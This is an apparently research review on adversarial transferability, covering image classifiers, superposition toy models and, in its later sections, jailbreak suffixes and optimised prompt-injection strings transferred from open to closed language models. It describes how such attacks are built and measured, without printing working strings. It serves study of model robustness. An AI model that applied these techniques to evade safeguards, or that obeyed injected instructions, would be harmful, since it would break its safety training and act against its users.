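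Transfer that persists after a change of data is just as ambiguous. Lizards and snakes both have scales, so a network trained on lizards and one trained on snakes could learn to use the same texture, and they could also develop similar internal scale detectors. Changing the training data alters both the patterns a network exploits and its internal features at the same time.

To separate the two explanations, researchers have to keep the data fixed and change what a network learns from them. Tramèr and colleagues did this in their XOR experiment, but used artificially altered images and two models of different types. Other researchers have changed how one network trains, or pushed two networks' activations apart.

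### A slightly robust source

In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) varied only the strength of the source network's adversarial training, measured by the length ε of the perturbations it was trained to resist. They used the same source architecture (ResNet-50), training images (ImageNet) and target networks throughout.

The most useful amount of robustness was to perturbations of length only 0.1. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values of an image, changes each value by less than a tenth of one step on the 0–255 scale. The attacks could change each value by up to 16 steps. The team attacked 1,000 photographs, each towards a randomly chosen class. The table shows how often some of the target models gave that class.

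| Target | Ordinary source | Source with ε = 0.1 | Source with ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40% | 79% | 62% |
| Inception-v3 | 44% | 73% | 55% |
| DenseNet-121 | 78% | 84% | 67% |
| ViT (transformer) | 4% | 33% | 36% |
| CLIP (image-text encoder) | 0.4% | 11% | 27% |

Stronger adversarial training eventually made the ResNet-50 a worse source for all these targets. But when the targets were themselves strongly robust, attacks from ordinary sources failed, and attacks from more robust sources succeeded more often.

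Springer and colleagues then tested whether the perturbations carry internal features from one network to another. They chose ten target photographs and altered 990 others until the source network's penultimate-layer activations resembled those for each target. The altered photographs are similar to the inverted images that Jones and co-authors used to compare robust networks, but with the change limited to 16/255. The team fed the altered and target photographs to a second network and measured the cosine similarity between its activations for the two.

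| Second network | Ordinary source | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| ViT | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| CLIP | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

The cosines rose and fell at roughly the same levels of robustness as the targeted rates. Springer and colleagues conclude that slightly robust networks rely on features that overlap with those of every ordinary network they tested, while two ordinary networks may share few features. On this view, an attack from an ordinary source often works by changing only a few very vulnerable features in the target. If that's right, even targeted transfer can succeed when two networks' features overlap little.

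However, the cosines are hard to interpret without a baseline, because two unrelated photographs can have a high cosine in some networks, for example if their activations are mostly positive. This probably explains CLIP's 0.53 with the ordinary source, since targeted attacks from that source almost never worked on CLIP. The changes along each row are therefore more informative than the values themselves. Even after ViT's cosine rises from 0.07 to 0.20, its two sets of activations are still far apart. The claim that the features are universal also goes further than the evidence, because every source was a ResNet-50 and most of the targets were trained on ImageNet.

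### Shared features or a smoother loss

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* offers another explanation: adversarial training smooths the source model's loss surface. If the loss has a minimum at a training image, the worst perturbation of length ε raises it by about ½σε², where σ is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. Training against that perturbation therefore lowers σ. On a smoother surface, an attack is less likely to end on a bump that only the source has.

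The paper measured curvature and gradient alignment for sources with increasing amounts of adversarial training. Curvature fell steeply at first and then levelled off, while the source's gradients became steadily less aligned with the targets'. This would explain why slightly robust sources improve transfer but highly robust ones reduce it. The falling alignment also seems to conflict with the idea that robust sources share more features with the targets, although gradients at a single point are only partial evidence of shared features.

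If smoothness is what matters, other ways of smoothing the source model should also improve transfer. The paper tested several methods that don't train on adversarial examples, using CIFAR-10, the same attack and a perturbation limit of 16/255. The table gives the targeted rate averaged over four target networks.

| How the source trained | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64% |
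| Adversarial training | 78% |
| Penalty on the loss gradient with respect to the image | 89% |
| Penalty on the output's sensitivity to the image | 91% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights in flat regions of the loss | 94% |

So attacks can transfer well from a source model that wasn't adversarially trained. The result was less clear on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. At the same limit, untargeted attacks succeeded 97% of the time from an adversarially trained source and 86% from one trained with sharpness-aware minimisation.

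These results weaken the case for universal features but don't refute it. Smoothing may work by reducing a network's reliance on patterns that other networks don't use. If so, the two explanations describe the same change. One could test this by repeating Springer and colleagues' activation experiment with source models that are smooth but have had no adversarial training. If the cosines rise just as much, robustness itself doesn't explain why the features transfer.

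The paper also shows that training two networks on the same photographs is not enough to make attacks transfer well. CutMix is a training method that pastes part of one photograph onto another and mixes their labels. A strong version reduced the source's targeted rates on the four CIFAR-10 networks from 54–85% to 4–5%. The original images and the architecture were unchanged, but CutMix changes the images the network sees during training, so this result doesn't fully separate the effect of the data from the effect of the training method.

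### Pushing two networks' activations apart

Wiedeman and Wang (2021), in *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*, directly changed the relation between two networks' representations. They first trained pairs of convolutional networks with the same architecture on MNIST digits, adding a loss term that kept their weights a chosen distance apart. Transfer didn't depend on this distance. However far apart the weights were, the two networks' activations in a late layer were almost perfectly linearly related, for both ordinary and adversarial images. This counts against the idea that attacks transfer because the networks have similar weights.

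They then trained pairs to weaken that linear relation. For each batch of images, they predicted the second network's late-layer activations from the first's by linear regression. R² is the share of the variation that the prediction captures. Apart from a small constant for numerical stability, the added penalty is

log(total variation / unexplained variation) = −log(1 − R²).

The penalty is 4.6 for an R² of 0.99 but only 0.9 for an R² of 0.6. Rotating or stretching a network's activations doesn't reduce the penalty, because the regression would undo the change.

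To show the penalty's effect, Wiedeman and Wang reduced each network's activations to a single number per image, along the direction in which they varied most. The R² between the two networks' numbers was 0.991 after ordinary training and 0.605 with the penalty. Transfer of both one-step and repeated gradient attacks fell considerably, though less for larger perturbations. Average accuracy changed little, from 94.5% to 95.4% for convolutional networks and from 98.2% to 96.2% for fully connected ones.

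This design bears most directly on whether shared data are enough to explain transfer. Both networks in a pair had the same images, labels and architecture, yet the penalty reduced transfer between them while leaving them about as accurate as before. Accurate networks trained on the same images therefore need not share all their weaknesses. The experiment also partly answers a question that Tramèr and colleagues left open, since it shows that networks of one design can share fewer attacks on real images too.

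But the penalty must have changed what the networks compute, because computing the same function with different activations would not have reduced transfer. It may have made the networks rely on different patterns in the images, and Wiedeman and Wang suspect that it diversifies the networks' non-robust features. The result therefore doesn't show that transfer depends on how networks represent a pattern internally.

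A simple example shows that this is possible. Suppose an image contains two patterns, each equal to +1 in one class and −1 in the other, plus independent noise with a variance of 0.3. Either pattern alone identifies the class about 97% of the time. If one network uses only the first pattern and the other uses only the second, the R² between them is (1/1.3)², or 0.59, because both patterns follow the class. Yet an attack that reverses only the first pattern has no effect on the second network. The networks differ in which patterns they use, which is the weakest sense of having different features.

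Wiedeman and Wang also varied how many layers two networks share. They built an auto-encoder with two parallel paths, applied the penalty between them, and attacked both at once. The paths at first shared four of their six layers. When they shared fewer, it was more likely that at least one path would still rebuild a digit that a classifier could recognise. This suggests that disturbances in shared layers reach both paths, and one would expect attacks to spread the same way between classifiers built on the same backbone.

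The penalty may also make each network harder to fool with any transferred attack. One could check this by building attacks on one member of a decorrelated pair and trying them on networks from other pairs. If transfer falls only between partners, the relation between their representations is responsible. Even then, photographs and digits contain too many unknown patterns for researchers to tell which ones each network uses. Synthetic data with controlled correlations can avoid this problem.

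## Feature geometry inside the network: superposition experiments

Superposition occurs when a network stores more features than a layer has dimensions. The feature directions then can't all be perpendicular, so activating one feature also changes the readout of others, which is called interference. Researchers can study superposition using synthetic data, because they can know every feature in advance and see how the network arranges them.

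In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Interference causes little error on such data because overlapping features are rarely active together, but an attacker can activate them in combinations that the data never contain.

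### An attack through an unrelated feature

This small example is adapted from *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026). Two networks each store three features in two dimensions. Both place cat at (1, 0) and dog at (0, 1), but they place wheels in different directions. The score for a class is the dot product of the activations and that class's direction. A photograph contains 0.8 units of cat evidence, 1 unit of dog evidence and no wheel evidence. An attacker then adds 0.2 units of wheel evidence.

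| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Direction for wheels | (0.71, −0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Cat and dog scores before | 0.80 and 1.00 | 0.80 and 1.00 |
| Cat and dog scores after | 0.94 and 0.86 | 0.94 and 1.14 |
| Answer after | cat | dog |

The attack fools network A without adding any evidence of a cat, but it fails on network B. Both networks store the same three features and give identical cat and dog scores for pictures without wheels. However, the wheel direction points partly away from the dog direction in A and partly towards it in B, so no rotation turns one arrangement into the other.

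In a wider layer, the attacker can spread the change over many features. If 100 unrelated features each have an overlap of 0.1 with the cat direction, raising each by only 0.02 raises the cat score by 100 × 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.2. These features may have nothing in common except their overlap with cat. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests that this is why adversarial perturbations look like noise.

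Elhage and colleagues found that their networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples as superposition formed, and that vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. They tentatively suggested that superposition could also explain transfer. If correlations in the data determine which features overlap, separately trained networks would have the same overlaps and so the same weaknesses. Correlations did affect how their networks arranged features. The networks tended to put features that never occur together in opposite directions, and features that always occur together at right angles or, if there was no room, side by side.

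### A task with a known answer

Stevinson and colleagues designed a classification task to test this idea. The input has one block of numbers for each of k classes, and the correct answer is the class whose block has the largest sum. Most of the numbers are 0 and the rest lie between 0 and 1. One weight matrix, W_e, compresses the input into m activations, and a second matrix computes the k class scores from them. When m is smaller than k, the class directions have to overlap, but the networks were still more than 95% accurate.

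Because the rule is known, the researchers could recompute the correct answer after every perturbation. They counted an attack as successful only if the network's answer changed and the correct answer didn't. Experiments on photographs have to assume that the correct label stays the same.

For a perturbation of limited length, the best way to raise the score of a target class t relative to the original class s is

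δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s),

where w_t and w_s are the directions from which the network reads the two scores. Each input value changes in proportion to v_i · (w_t − w_s), where v_i is the direction along which that value moves the activations. For an attack from dog to cat on network A, this is 1 for cat evidence, −1 for dog evidence and 1.41 for wheels, so the unrelated feature changes most. On network B it is 0 for wheels.

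The team compared this formula with perturbations found by projected gradient descent. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, while random directions had a similarity of about 0. The close match is not very surprising, because the formula gives the gradient of the score difference in any linear network, with or without superposition, and an attack that follows gradients should find it.

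Changing the amount of superposition is a better test. When the networks had as many activations as classes, the researchers found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts at any size they tried. With two activations, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. In another experiment, they forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not affect that class's inputs, as expected if attacks work through overlap between directions.

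### Correlations, geometry and transfer

To find out whether the data determine the overlaps, Stevinson and colleagues trained ten networks from different random weights in each of three conditions:

- **Uncorrelated:** every input value is active or inactive independently.
- **Paired:** the classes come in pairs, and when an input of one class is active, so is its partner in the other.
- **Global:** the classes form a circle, like the months of the year, and neighbouring classes are often active together.

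The experiments measured the geometric similarity of two networks by computing the cosine between every two class directions in each network, then correlating the two lists of cosines. Rotating a network's activations doesn't affect the result. For each of the 45 possible pairs of networks, the experiments also tested attacks built on one network against the other.

| Condition | Similarity, 6 classes in 2 dimensions | Similarity, 90 classes in 30 dimensions | Transfer rate |
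|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5% |
| Paired | 0.47 | 0.25 | 33% |
| Global | 0.92 | 0.80 | 98% |

Within each condition, all the networks had the same design and learned the same task from the same kind of data. With uncorrelated inputs, many arrangements of the class directions work equally well, and each network settled on its own arrangement. Shared data alone therefore didn't produce much transfer. With global correlations, nearly all the networks arrived at the same arrangement, up to rotation, and nearly all attacks transferred.

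This changes the question of whether transfer comes from shared data statistics or from shared internal features, because in this task the data statistics act through the features. Correlations in the data constrain which feature directions overlap, the overlaps determine which perturbations work, and networks with the same overlaps share attacks. Evidence that the data matter is therefore not evidence against shared feature geometry.

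However, the experiment can't show whether attacks transfer because the networks share geometry or because they compute similar functions. In these networks, the direction that represents evidence for a class is nearly the same as the direction used to compute its score, so the dot products between class directions are also roughly the amounts by which each input changes each score. Two networks with the same dot products therefore compute nearly the same function and must share attacks. Deeper networks can compute the same function with different geometry, so a 98% transfer rate between two image classifiers wouldn't show that their features are arranged the same way.

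The global condition has a second explanation. If neighbouring classes tend to be active together, evidence for one class makes its neighbour a better guess than a class on the far side of the circle. A network that can't store every total exactly may benefit from using this pattern, and an attacker can reverse it. The networks may share attacks because they learned the same predictive pattern and store it in the overlap between directions.

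The geometry also depends on the number of dimensions, not only on correlations between features. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues trained networks to compress and reconstruct 12 features with circular correlations. Networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle. Those with six to ten used pairs of opposite directions, and those with 12 made the features perpendicular. The circle is useful when dimensions are scarce because interference between correlated features can help reconstruction. For example, in a network trained on which words occur together in Wikipedia text, "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas".

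Two networks of different widths could therefore learn different overlaps from the same data. Stevinson and colleagues compared only networks of the same size, so their result doesn't explain why attacks transfer between different architectures. One could test this by measuring transfer between narrow and wide networks in the global condition.

### Overlapping classes in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then looked for the same mechanism in image classifiers, mostly vision transformers trained from scratch. They inserted a narrow layer just before the classification head, the final set of weights that turns activations into class scores. Each class has a direction in this head, which they could read from the weights.

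They tested whether overlaps in the head predict the side effects of an attack. An attack that turned "truck" into "car", for instance, also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". For every class c, they compared the perturbation's estimated effect on its score with the overlap w_c · (w_t − w_s). They left out the original and target classes, whose scores the attack changes by design. These are the results for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with a perturbation limit of 2/255:

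| Width of the narrow layer | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between class directions | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Correlation between overlaps and side effects | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Agreement of overlaps between training runs | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 58% | 78% | 88% | 89% |
| Accuracy under attack | 12% | 13% | 13% | 14% |

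The correlation was also higher with narrower layers on the other three image datasets and in two other architectures. One of these, a ResNet-50, kept an accuracy of at least 94% on CIFAR-10 at every width, so the effect doesn't depend on a loss of accuracy. The researchers also strengthened weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, in networks without a narrow layer. The number of dimensions that accounted for most of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

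However, the correlation partly follows from the architecture. The head is linear, so once an attack has moved the activations, the change in each class's score depends only on that class's direction. With two dimensions, any movement that raises the "car" score and lowers the "truck" score is likely to change the other scores in much the way expected from the overlaps. The high correlations for very narrow layers are therefore weaker evidence than they appear to be.

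Accuracy under attack is a larger problem for the idea that superposition in the head explains adversarial vulnerability in general. Widening the layer from a width of two to ten removed most of the overlap but raised accuracy under attack only from 12% to 14%, whereas removing superposition in the synthetic task removed the attacks. Stevinson and colleagues point out that robustness to ordinary corruptions such as blur did improve, so adversarial vulnerability isn't simply a lack of capacity. Most of the vulnerability in the wider networks must come from something other than overlapping classes in the last layer, perhaps superposition in earlier layers.

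The result most relevant to transfer is that different training runs produced similar overlaps, with correlations between runs ranging from 0.80 to 0.99 across the four datasets. Similar classes such as cat and dog lay closer together, which suggests that the images determine much of the arrangement. But the researchers didn't measure whether attacks transferred between these image classifiers. The rise from 5% to 98% comes only from the synthetic task.

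The agreement disappeared when they fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained transformer on CIFAR-10. The class directions were then about equally spaced, and their order varied randomly between runs. The researchers suggest that the fine-tuned networks rarely confused any classes, so nothing favoured one arrangement over another. These networks would make a good test of the theory because they share a backbone but not the arrangement of their class directions. If attacks still transfer well between them, the geometry of the head can't be the main reason.

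Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is enough to cause adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary. They expect it to matter most where capacity is limited. Their image tests cover only the classification head, because its features have known labels. Applying the theory to earlier layers would first require finding the features there.

### Less superposition in robust networks

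Gorton and Lewis go further and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and varied how often each feature was active. Sparser features led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were more vulnerable. The one exception was that vulnerability dropped when the features formed opposite pairs, so the arrangement of the features evidently matters as well as their number.

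They then reversed the experiment by training the networks on adversarial examples, which reduced superposition. In the networks they compared directly, adversarial training roughly halved the average interference. Elhage and colleagues had also briefly tried adversarial training, but needed attacks 80% as large as the input to remove superposition completely.

To study superposition in a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis used versions of ResNet-18 with different amounts of adversarial training on ImageNet. Nobody knows the true features of such a network, so they estimated superposition with sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a few directions chosen from a large set. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of more robust networks more accurately, as expected if those networks stored fewer overlapping features. Gorton and Lewis could think of no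 other explanation, but the activations of robust networks might instead be easier to rebuild because they vary along fewer directions.

In the network's last stage, attacks by projected gradient descent activated 2.8 times as many of the autoencoder's features as ordinary images did, while a one-step attack activated only 2% more than ordinary images. The larger increase fits the idea that attacks work by combining many small interferences, although any strong disturbance might activate more features. The researchers could not change superposition directly in a real network, so for ResNet-18 they tested only whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse.

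They didn't test transfer. Their explanation is that networks tend to overlap features that rarely occur together, so networks trained on similar data will overlap the same ones. Stevinson and colleagues later confirmed a version of this prediction in their synthetic task.

### Superposition and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to non-robust features, which are properties of the data. According to Stevinson and colleagues, whether a feature is fragile also depends on the network. The same feature can be robust in a network where its direction is perpendicular to the directions that matter for the decision, and fragile in one where it overlaps with them.

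In the uncorrelated condition, evidence for a third class doesn't help a network choose between the first two, but the network may respond to it anyway because of how it packed the feature directions. This weakness is closer to what Nakkiran calls a bug than to a non-robust feature, and, like the attacks he built, the attacks in this condition rarely transferred. When the data have strong correlations, networks pack their features in the same way and the attacks transfer. Superposition could therefore produce both kinds of adversarial example.

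It's less clear whether superposition explains why a network can learn to recognise real cats from relabelled adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis propose that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful circuits. The formula for the best perturbation gives this some support. In the best attack on network A, most of the change raises real cat evidence and lowers real dog evidence, which a new network could learn from, though about 41% (1.41 out of 3.41) is in unrelated wheels. Repeating the relabelling experiment in the synthetic task, where the content of every perturbation is known, would show how much this evidence contributes to what the new network learns.

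In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tries to connect the two accounts. He trained small networks to reconstruct 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and treated the weak ones as non-robust. Adversarial training made the networks drop exactly those 70 at every level of sparsity he tested, even where ordinary training kept all 100. He concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition by removing non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack. But the attacks had a length of roughly 1, while the weak features never exceeded 0.2, so an attack could easily mask them. The task also had no labels, and non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues define them, must help predict a label.

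## Jailbreak suffixes tried on closed language models

Researchers know every feature that a network has to store in a synthetic task, but far less about a closed language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude. The company sells access to the model's answers but doesn't release its weights and usually doesn't disclose its training data. Transfer to a closed model is interesting partly because a different company built it, with its own data and methods.

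Developers use safety training to make language models refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a crime. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, including refusals. In preference optimisation, developers adjust the model towards answers that people or another model rate more highly. A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained model answer a harmful request, and a jailbreak suffix is a string added to the end of the request to do this. Researchers find these suffixes, which are often meaningless to people, by automated search on open models, whose weights anyone can download. They then try the suffixes on other models.

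A suffix is easy to notice, unlike a faint image perturbation, but the request before it stays readable, so it is still clear that the model should refuse. The model usually either answers or refuses, so two models that both answer when given the same suffix are weaker evidence of shared features than two image classifiers that choose the same wrong label out of 1,000.

### The first results on commercial models

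In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) built three suffixes using smaller and larger versions of two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco. They built two of the suffixes on the Vicuna models and the third on all four models, then tried them on five closed models with 388 new harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests that each closed model answered.

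| Closed model | No suffix | Better of two Vicuna suffixes | Suffix from all four sources | At least one of four strings works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2% | 34% | 47% | 87% |
| GPT-4 | 8% | 35% | 29% | 47% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 32% | 36% | 66% |
| Claude 1 (Instant) | 0% | 3% | 38% | 48% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |

The fourth string in the last column joins the three suffixes together. (The paper's text gives slightly higher figures for the GPT models, 88% and 54%.)

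Claude 1 answered almost no requests with the Vicuna suffixes, but it answered 38% with the suffix built on all four models. It evidently shared weaknesses with the open models that the search on Vicuna alone had not found. Attacks on image classifiers showed the same pattern when researchers added more source networks. The very large gap between GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 therefore does not establish that one shares more with Vicuna than the other.

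Zou and colleagues also noticed that some of the suffixes were partly readable, with fragments that resembled garbled instructions to comply. Such a fragment could transfer because every model trained on English text follows English instructions, in which case the models share an understanding of English rather than a hidden flaw. Other suffixes had much less visible structure, so this probably doesn't explain all of the transfer.

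### Did GPT-3.5 pass its weaknesses to Vicuna?

Vicuna's developers fine-tuned it on conversations with ChatGPT, so it learned partly by imitating GPT-3.5. Zou and colleagues suspected that this explains some of the gap. Lukas and colleagues had found that image classifiers trained on another network's labels inherit some of its weaknesses, and a suffix that jailbreaks Vicuna may also jailbreak GPT-3.5 for the same reason.

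The figures only partly fit this account. PaLM 2, a Google model, has no known connection to Vicuna, but the better Vicuna suffix worked on it nearly as often as on GPT-3.5 (though the team gave the suffix more chances to work on PaLM 2). The two Claude models come from the same company but differ by 46 percentage points in the last column. Differences in safety training or outside defences seem more likely to explain that gap than descent from ChatGPT.

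A direct test would be to train an imitator of each closed model and check whether suffixes built on it work best against the model it imitates. Zou and colleagues proposed this and took a step towards it by building suffixes on open models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs. These suffixes had a higher average success rate across a set of closed models than suffixes from the other sources. But this average doesn't test the idea, because inheritance should help mainly against Claude. Angell, Brinkmann and He later ran controlled distillation tests on open models (*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, 2025).

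### Thirteen open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested how consistently such suffixes transfer, using 13 open models. They rebuilt three suffixes on each of the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco. They then measured how much each suffix raised the share of harmful answers compared with the request alone, so that requests the model would have answered anyway didn't count.

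Transfer was inconsistent. Suffixes from two of the three combinations had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat, and those built only on Vicuna had some effect on Guanaco-7B. The suffixes had little or no effect on other models, such as OpenChat-3.5. The average increase was zero on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B.

The type of safety training a model had received predicted its vulnerability to transferred suffixes better than its design did. The Llama 2, Gemma and Starling models had all gone through preference optimisation, and suffixes almost never transferred to them. Suffixes didn't even transfer reliably between the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models, in either direction. Models whose safety training consisted only of supervised fine-tuning were much easier to jailbreak.

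This is weak evidence that the models have little in common, because attacks on the preference-optimised models mostly failed even on the models they were built on. Suffixes built on the larger Llama 2 model raised its own rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average.

Meade and colleagues also fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B, which has no safety training, on answers from the Llama 2 7B chat model. The resulting model gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of harmful requests without suffixes, averaged over five test sets, compared with 0% for the chat model. But adding jailbreak suffixes easily got it to give harmful answers.

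This experiment also complicates the lineage explanation. The imitator was one of 21 sources or combinations of sources that Meade and colleagues used to attack other models, and almost none of the attacks worked on the Llama 2 7B chat model. The imitator and its teacher descend from the same pretrained weights, and the imitator had trained on the teacher's answers. Attacks can fail to transfer even between models this closely related, so shared lineage clearly doesn't guarantee transfer. The two models probably still share many internal features despite the failed transfer.

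Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) also found that transfer depends on the target model. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, they report that suffixes transferred better from Llama 3.2 to Qwen 2.5, which has weaker safety training, than from Qwen to Llama. As with image classifiers, similarity between the models can't by itself explain why transfer is better in one direction.

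### What the success rates count

Meade and colleagues reproduced the high rate on GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They drew no firm conclusions from these results because too much about closed models is unknown. The rates also depend heavily on how researchers count successes.

In the last column of Zou and colleagues' table, a request counts as a success if any of four strings works. That is a sensible measure of risk, since an attacker can try all four, but it exaggerates how often one suffix transfers. PaLM 2 gave varying answers, so the team also checked eight answers for each request and counted a success if any of them was harmful. If every answer to every request had the same chance of being harmful, a chance of about 5.4% per answer would be enough to produce the 36% in the table.

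Success also depends on the choice of suffix. Ball and colleagues built 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on every model they studied, and the suffixes varied widely in how many requests they worked on. A suffix could fail on the request it was built for and still work on others. A paper that reports only its best suffix therefore describes the upper end of this range. Random strings of the same length would be a useful control, as noise is for images, but Zou and colleagues compared their suffixes only with the request alone and the request with a simple hand-written addition.

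Measuring success also requires deciding whether an answer is harmful. According to Meade and colleagues, the original study counted an answer as a success if it contained no typical refusal phrases. Zou and colleagues describe a stricter standard, a reasonable attempt to do what the request asks, which they say may involve human judgement. Meade and colleagues relied mainly on a separate model trained to recognise harmful content, but used the refusal-phrase check in their reproduction of the GPT-3.5 result.

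An answer that isn't a refusal may still be harmless. A confused model may produce nonsense, ask what the user means, or change the subject. *Snare* (2026) describes an extreme case, a defence that trains models to give harmless answers that don't look like refusals. Under one attack, 100% of the answers that looked successful to the attacker were harmless on two of the defended models, and 96% were on a third. A check for refusal phrases would have reported these models as highly vulnerable to jailbreaks.

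Angell and colleagues add that a single answer is an unreliable measure because GPT-4 could respond differently to the same input, even at settings meant to prevent this. They collect ten answers per input and have another model score each for how harmful and how useful it is. They report both the average and the highest score to distinguish a jailbreak that works nearly every time from one that works once in ten.

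Better experiments can fix these choices, but outsiders still can't see inside closed systems. A company may place a filter in front of its model, so that a blocked request never reaches the model's features. Zou and colleagues suspected that Claude's chat interface had such a filter. A company can also add hidden instructions to every conversation or update the model without announcing it. Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about their results before publication and expected their published examples to stop working. If the same strings fail in a later test, the company may have trained the model against them.

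High transfer rates are also hard to explain when a model's training data are undisclosed. Suffixes may transfer because the closed model was trained on text written by the source model or a related one, or because both models learned the same statistical patterns from the same web pages. A low rate on a closed model therefore shows very little, and a high rate, if measured with a strict judge and a proper baseline, shows that the two models share a weakness but not why they share it.

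### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Much of the later work still uses GPT-3.5 as a target. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reports that a suffix built on Vicuna worked on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but success rates were low on GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2 Flash. Vicuna inheriting its weaknesses from ChatGPT could explain this difference. However, GPT-3.5 may just be an easy target, since *SALSA* (2026) reports very high success on GPT-3.5 Turbo with suffixes derived from Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1.

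*SALSA* also reports that a rival method's success on GPT-4o depended sharply on which open models its suffixes came from. It attributes the transfer to a structure the suffixes share. Even if that's right, that structure is in the suffixes, not in the models' internal features.

*Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) found that suffixes succeeded in 15.5% of attempts on GPT-3.5 and 17% on GPT-4, compared with 9% on Llama 2, the source model. The paper takes this as a sign of fundamental weaknesses shared across architectures. But the higher success rates on the targets may reflect properties of those models more than features they share with Llama 2. GPT-4 also answered 8% of Zou and colleagues' requests without a suffix, so some of the 17% may not be due to transfer.

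Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested newer closed models in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, which provides the clearest comparison of related and unrelated models. They studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. The optimised strings resemble jailbreak suffixes, but the attacker wants an unauthorised action rather than a forbidden answer. This makes success easier to judge, because a program can check whether the agent sent an email or moved money.

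They optimised strings on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, either for one task or for many tasks at once. They kept only strings that had worked on it at least some of the time, and tried them on seven other models:

| Model | Strings for one task | Strings for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61% | 48% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 30% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 22% | 22% |
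| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The attacks transferred to a Qwen model almost 60 times the size of the source model but hardly ever to another company's model. We would expect this sharp drop outside the family if transfer came mainly from inheritance or from one developer's shared data and methods. Hofer and colleagues conclude that such strings are largely specific to a model family.

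All the unrelated targets in this comparison, however, were well-defended commercial models. A different method, which writes readable attacks and refines them directly against GPT-5, also succeeded less than 5% of the time. The suffixes would therefore rarely have worked on GPT-5, whatever it shared with Qwen. A better test would use an open model from another family that is about as easy to attack as the Qwen models.

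Jailbreaks other than suffixes do transfer between model families. In *JailBound* (2026), attacks built on Qwen2.5-14B succeeded 21% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 30% on GPT-4.1, 36% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 41% on the open model Llama 3.1 8B. Claude again had the lowest rate, even though Qwen, unlike Vicuna, is not known for imitating ChatGPT. This makes it more likely that the 2023 gap came partly from differences between companies' defences, and not only from Vicuna's link to ChatGPT. The newest closed models in all these tests date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for their replacements.

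## Open-weight language models: internal similarity and transfer

Tests on closed models can't show whether jailbreaks transfer best between models that are alike internally. Open-weight models make this comparison possible.

### Similarity and shared weaknesses in 20 models

Angell and colleagues compared 20 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 known jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 test inputs. Each model answered each input ten times, and each answer received a score from 0 to 1. An input's strength on a model is the average of the ten scores, and the input succeeds if the highest score is at least 0.5.

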